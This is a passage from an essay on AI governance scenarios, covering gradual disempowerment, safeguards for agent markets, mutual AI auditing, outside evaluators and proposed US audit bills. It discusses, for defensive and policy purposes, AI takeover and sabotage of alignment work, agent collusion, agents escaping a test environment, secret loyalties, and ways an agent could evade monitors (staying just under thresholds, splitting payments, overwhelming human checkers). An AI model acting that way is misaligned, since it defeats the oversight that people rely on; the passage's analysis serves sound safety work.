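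The critics expect the cost to be closer to a one-off, because a well-aligned AI could run a company at full speed for its owners without consulting them. That may be right for owners who only want profits. But an owner who also wants to understand and judge the company's decisions has to spend time on this every year, while competitors do not.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct a scenario in which nobody stays in control. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt the models. AI systems that sometimes pursue worthless aims give their users an advantage. These users come to believe that the AI's aims deserve respect, or that the distant future doesn't matter, and prefer assistants that play down the danger. More cautious people use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the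 world's resources shrinks. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still guessed that outcomes in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

These outcomes may feel much the same to somebody who owns no shares. Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence, and disagree mainly about whether the richest and most powerful would too. Voting does not guarantee people influence, because a vote has an effect only if the institutions that carry out the result still respond to the winner.

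According to the critique, handing decisions to AI also may not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and if AI were well aligned and much wiser, insisting that humans decide could be like leaving the decisions to a ten-year-old. This is a good reason to take AI's advice but a weaker reason to give up the power to reject it, because without that power people would have no remedy if the AI turned out to be less well aligned than it seemed.

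### Whether the past is a guide

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries without making people irrelevant. A threshing machine could not drive a train or teach a class, so displaced workers and their children eventually found other jobs. The argument for gradual disempowerment is about AI that can do those other jobs too, so past automation is weak evidence against it. The argument fails, however, if there is enough valuable work that AI never learns to do well.

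Modern societies also support many people who do not work. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* asks why economies have not already abandoned them. Another reader answers that people who work care about relatives who cannot, but adds that societies have sometimes murdered or sterilised people they considered useless. Children, pensioners and disabled people also benefit from voters and workers who can defend them. Their situation shows that goodwill matters, but it does not show how well goodwill would last if almost nobody had bargaining power.

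Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing effects that speed up the process but not reactions that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may organise better than earlier workers did, though they might face an opposing bloc of people whose jobs depend on AI companies.

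He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, and China's government tightly controls companies, so AI may spread through institutions at different speeds. In Critch's story, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind, but that assumes trade and military competition leave them no other choice.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more turbulence than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not to expect that people would win. He admits that the early machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. The screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 had power because studios needed new scripts, and a studio that could get equally good scripts from AI could have outlasted the strike. Resistance is therefore likely to work best while institutions still need people, but that is also when people can most easily dismiss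 the danger.

### Whether a takeover would come first

If AI improved itself very quickly and was badly misaligned, it could seize control long before courts, markets and cultures had changed much. If it was very well aligned, it could help people prevent a gradual loss of human control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore suggests that gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks when AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. The paper doubts that this would last, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems with fairly good aims would probably solve the remaining problems, while systems with bad aims might sabotage the work, which would again create the risk of a takeover.

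The critique allows for a third possibility, in which AI systems neither help nor sabotage but care only about getting a good score. It also allows that people might solve the technical problem and then choose to build AI that flatters its users or serves an institution. In that case, more research on making AI obey its developers would not help.

One of the paper's authors says that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment comes from his belief that it makes a takeover more likely, though he concedes that the paper does not explain this connection very well. An agency, army or company that has handed its decisions to AI has fewer people who could notice a hostile system or work without it. On this view, it matters less which danger comes first, because a gradual loss of influence can make a sudden one easier.

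Another argument in the critique is that people can wait, because a slow problem will be easier to understand once it has begun and better AI will help solve it. Waiting works only if people still have enough influence to act on what they learn. The time available could also be short. One reader of the follow-up post likes the argument but worries that the word "gradual" suggests decades, when the whole process could take a few months to several years.

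## Choosing safeguards without knowing which scenario will come

Governments and laboratories have to choose safeguards before they know whether one project will dominate, capability will spread, or institutions will gradually come to run on AI. Each scenario calls for a different kind of test. If one laboratory has by far the best AI, outsiders need to test its model and find out who gives it orders. If general ability comes from many agents working together, testing each agent separately leaves the group untested. If institutions come to run on AI, a benefits agency could buy a system that passes every test and still treat claimants badly because of how it uses the system.

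| Scenario | Unit to evaluate | Warning sign | Who can intervene | What the usual tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | The leading model and the people who control it | The laboratory's best internal model pulls further ahead of anything outsiders can use | The laboratory's staff, its government, and rivals that are still close behind | Secret loyalties, and how the model behaves when it does not expect a test |
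| **Distributed** | The network of agents | Groups of agents solve problems that no member can, and a few agents begin to coordinate the rest | Whoever runs the marketplace or the servers, and each owner for their own agents | Collusion and shared faults that appear only when agents interact |
| **Hybrid** | The institution, including its staff and rules | Reviewers stop catching planted errors, and elections change less | Legislatures, courts and managers, while staff can still work without the AI | Good figures that hide a bad aim, and officials who only sign |

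Wider tests are also less reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that going from one model to a whole system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she says, and she thinks researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

### Four layers around a market of agents

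Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for the distributed scenario: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and regulation from outside. They don't expect any one layer to be enough.

The market's design is the main defence. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent wants a forecast of how many masks the hospital will need this winter. In an insulated market, the purchasing agent can hire only registered agents, each with a digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The forecasting agent is registered as a data analyst, so the market lets it read the purchasing records but not run code. It cannot browse the open internet, so it gets the latest flu figures through an approved gateway. If the task is high-stakes, it must also deposit a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer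 finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Another AI judges whether the forecast meets the terms of the contract, and software then releases the payment. A person approves the order for masks before any money leaves the market.

The market keeps a log that nobody can alter. It also has circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If agents suddenly deal with each other much faster than usual, or one group takes an unusually large share of the computing power, the market can raise its fees, slow those agents down or pause all non-essential activity. Fees can also discourage smaller harms. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies makes everybody else's searches slower and less accurate. The market would therefore charge it a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for something new.

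Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let a careful agent charge more. They admit that this is difficult, because the risks of a complex task are sometimes impossible to estimate in advance.

The second layer sets standards that each agent must meet before it enters the market and while it trades there. The agent has to resist manipulation by other agents, run in its own closed environment, leave a record of its decisions, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because if the forecaster has passed parts of its work to 20 others, they will keep running after it stops. The market therefore has to track everything the forecaster started.

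The third layer is monitoring for patterns across the market, such as growing dependence on one agent or signs of collusion. Some limits would be secret, because if an agent knew that 1,000 messages a minute would attract attention, it could send 999. Certified human overseers would have the power to investigate and intervene. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones.

The fourth layer is regulation. When several agents cause harm together, each owner may be able to show that their own agent did nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law deals with a similar problem by holding the whole firm liable, and they think the law could treat groups of agents the same way. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the worst, which would keep them out of any market that required insurance. Regulators would also limit how much computing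 power one agent or owner could gather, and countries would agree on basic standards so that dangerous agents could not operate from places with weaker rules.

Nobody has built the whole system, and many of its parts do not yet exist in a usable form.

### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

The basic sign of a patchwork AGI is that groups of agents routinely solve problems that no single member can. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents work together to find stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". Because a patchwork AGI may emerge gradually, they would set thresholds for these measurements and also watch their trends.

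Such a map might have helped OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent that became a coordinator would probably have stood out as a hub.

The basic sign can also give false alarms. An airline's agent and a hotel's agent can together rearrange a trip that neither could alone, but only because each has access to its own company's bookings. A fairer test would be to give one strong agent the group's tools and access and check whether the group still did better. Monitors could not test every group in a large market this way, so they would have to choose the groups that already looked unusual on the map.

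People may be part of the network too. If a group of AI agents sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The planning system that manages the benefits agency's caseworkers comes close to this, although the director still sets its overall target. Someone monitoring only messages between agents would miss the doctors and caseworkers who supply abilities the system lacks.

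### What insulation costs

Agents are useful because they can act on the world, but any channel through which they act could also let a dangerous system escape or do damage. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. A completely sealed market of agents would be safest, but an agent inside it could not buy real goods such as masks. They therefore prefer a market with a limited number of channels to the outside, which people define, monitor and control.

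Checking every action that leaves the market would soon require a large staff. If agents take 10,000 actions a day that affect the outside world, and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the market needs about 42 checkers working eight hours a day. At a million actions a day, it needs about 4,200. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human checks may become impractical, and that a very capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. The checkers could review only large payments, but an agent could then split a large payment into many small ones.

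Insulation can also fail. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that the company controlled and that had no customers who needed access to the outside world. A market connected to banks, hospitals and shops would be harder to insulate.

Most people might not want to use an insulated market anyway. Muse deals with websites and strangers on the open internet because its users want it to. A hospital or bank may accept a slower and more limited agent because mistakes there can do serious damage, and Tomašev and colleagues propose starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. But consumers would probably choose the more useful agent unless the law or their insurers stopped them.

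These safeguards are meant for a distributed world, but they also bring back some of the risk of a centralised one, because somebody has to keep the register of agents, hold the bonds and operate the circuit breakers. A company, government or patchwork AGI that captured these controls could switch off the safeguards or use them against its opponents. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger but offer little beyond the hope that the people in charge can be kept accountable.

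### AI systems that audit one another

Evans and colleagues would avoid having a single overseer. Developers usually align a model by training it on people's ratings of its answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents, and instead propose "institutional alignment", which would give agents lasting roles and norms like those of courts, markets and bureaucracies.

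Governments would have AI systems built around values such as transparency, equity and due process. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups of applicants. A court's AI might check whether risk assessments by another branch of government meet constitutional standards. Private companies' AI systems would in turn check the government's. Evans and colleagues fear that without such systems, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading systems colluding in ways too complex for the graduates to follow.

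*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and Bracale Syrnikov, 2026) also focuses mainly on collusion. It argues that agents can each be aligned and still drift into colluding, and that audits of single agents cannot detect this. It proposes a "governance graph" that would set out the norms and who enforces them, with rewards and sanctions to make collusion unprofitable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating the jobs of making rules, carrying out work and judging the results, so that no agent would judge its own work. That paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan's foundation has a crypto token that the scheme would use.

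Mutual auditing suits the hybrid scenario better than an insulated market does, because it concerns the institutions that make decisions about people. But Evans and colleagues' proposal is much less detailed than Tomašev and colleagues'. It leaves out what happens when two auditors disagree and how a government would verify that an AI holds the values it was meant to have.

They propose that the auditors audit each other, as the branches of the American government do. This works only if the auditors are independent and somebody acts on their findings. Suppose the labour department's AI finds that a company's hiring algorithm rejects too many older applicants, and the company's AI disputes the statistics. A third AI could decide between them, but if all three run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. Even if the third AI correctly sides with the labour department, somebody with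 legal authority still has to order the company to stop.

The final auditors should therefore be people who can dismiss the others, such as judges, legislators and, in the end, voters. They do not have to repeat all the work. If an AI audits 10,000 decisions and wrongly approves 3 per cent of them, a random sample of 100 re-examined by specialists has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its mistakes. But the specialists also have to recognise the mistake, which gets harder as the decisions become more complex.

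Overseeing many AI agents that work together is already hard. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, admitted that we lack good ways to do it, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### A calculation with invented numbers

A government deciding whether to merge its country's AI companies could estimate how likely each scenario is, how dangerous it would be, and how a merger would change the odds. The numbers below are invented.

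| | Centralised | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a merger | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Probability with a merger | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

Without a merger, the total risk is 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10, or 13 per cent. With one, it is 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, or 16 per cent. The merger raises the risk because it doubles the probability of the most dangerous scenario.

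The merger could still be worthwhile if it also made the centralised scenario safer. After the merger, the distributed and hybrid scenarios contribute four points of risk, so the centralised one can contribute at most nine to keep the total at or below 13. Because the centralised scenario has a probability of 0.6, nine points corresponds to a 15 per cent risk within that scenario. The merger is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk from 20 per cent to below 15.

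The answer depends as much on the other scenarios. If the distributed scenario carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 10, the total would be 17.5 per cent with or without the merger, even if the merger did nothing to make a single project safer.

The calculation assumes that exactly one scenario will happen, but one can follow another. Suppose the world first has many comparable AI systems, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and then one project pulls ahead, with a 20 per cent risk in that second period. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in both periods is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the total risk is 28 per cent, higher than for either scenario alone.

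Scenarios can also overlap. The benefits agency might depend on one laboratory's model while claimants use thousands of independent agents to file their claims. All three kinds of risk would be present at once, and a fault in the laboratory's model could weaken the agency just as those agents were exploiting it. The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad and ignores whether a government could undo its policy if its estimates were wrong.

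### Measures that help in every scenario

Some measures are worth taking however likely each scenario is. Forethought recommends research into better security and ways to prevent secret loyalties, because both would help with one leading project or several. They would also help institutions. A secret loyalty is dangerous in a laboratory's best model, a personal agent or the system that decides benefits claims.

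Outside evaluators also belong in this group, and some began working inside laboratories in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

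In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable if the danger comes from spreading the technology, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

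OpenAI's evaluators have less access. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

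Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays one of them, Accenture, directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

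Audits required by law would not depend on a laboratory's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

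Anthropic has drafted a rival bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a major disaster. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but no other part of the government could stop its development or use. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a government to use safety as a pretext for controlling a company, but it could also slow the response to an emergency.

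Congress had not passed a federal AI law by the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that both parties are interested in legislating but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Independent audits can help in every scenario, but these bills mainly suit the centralised one. The FRONTIER Act focuses on the few companies that build the most advanced models, so it could miss a dangerous network of cheap agents from many small firms. Anthropic's draft would allow a suspension only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A benefits agency that slowly stopped serving the public would never meet that test. Auditing such an agency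 would mean planting errors, interviewing claimants and checking whether staff could still work without the AI.

### Measures that help in one scenario and harm in another

Limits on access make misuse harder when attackers have the advantage, but they leave the most powerful systems with a small group. OpenAI and Google restricted some of their most capable systems in the autumn of 2026. Delaying release for a few weeks while defenders repair their software does little to concentrate power, but a permanent limit would help create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

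Forethought suggests a compromise to stop the leading project from keeping its capabilities to itself. The project would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. If effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year, those models would be roughly a year behind. Rivals could stay close behind the leader without the weights becoming public, although each buyer would be another place they could be stolen from.

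Publishing the weights does more to free users from a laboratory's control, but it gives attackers the same freedom. Whether it lowers the total risk therefore depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose it cuts the risk in the centralised scenario from 20 to 17 per cent and raises the risk in the distributed one from 10 to 14 per cent. With the original probabilities from the invented example, the total risk rises from 13 to 13.3 per cent. If the centralised scenario instead has a 50 per cent chance and the distributed one 10 per cent, the total falls from 15 to 13.9 per cent.

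Laboratories still decide model by model whether to publish weights, as Meta has with its Muse models. When the forecast is very uncertain, there is a case for waiting, because a laboratory cannot recall weights once it has published them. Restrictions can also be hard to undo if the companies and officials who benefit from them decide when they end. A government could reduce that danger by setting an end date in advance and requiring a public vote to extend the restrictions.
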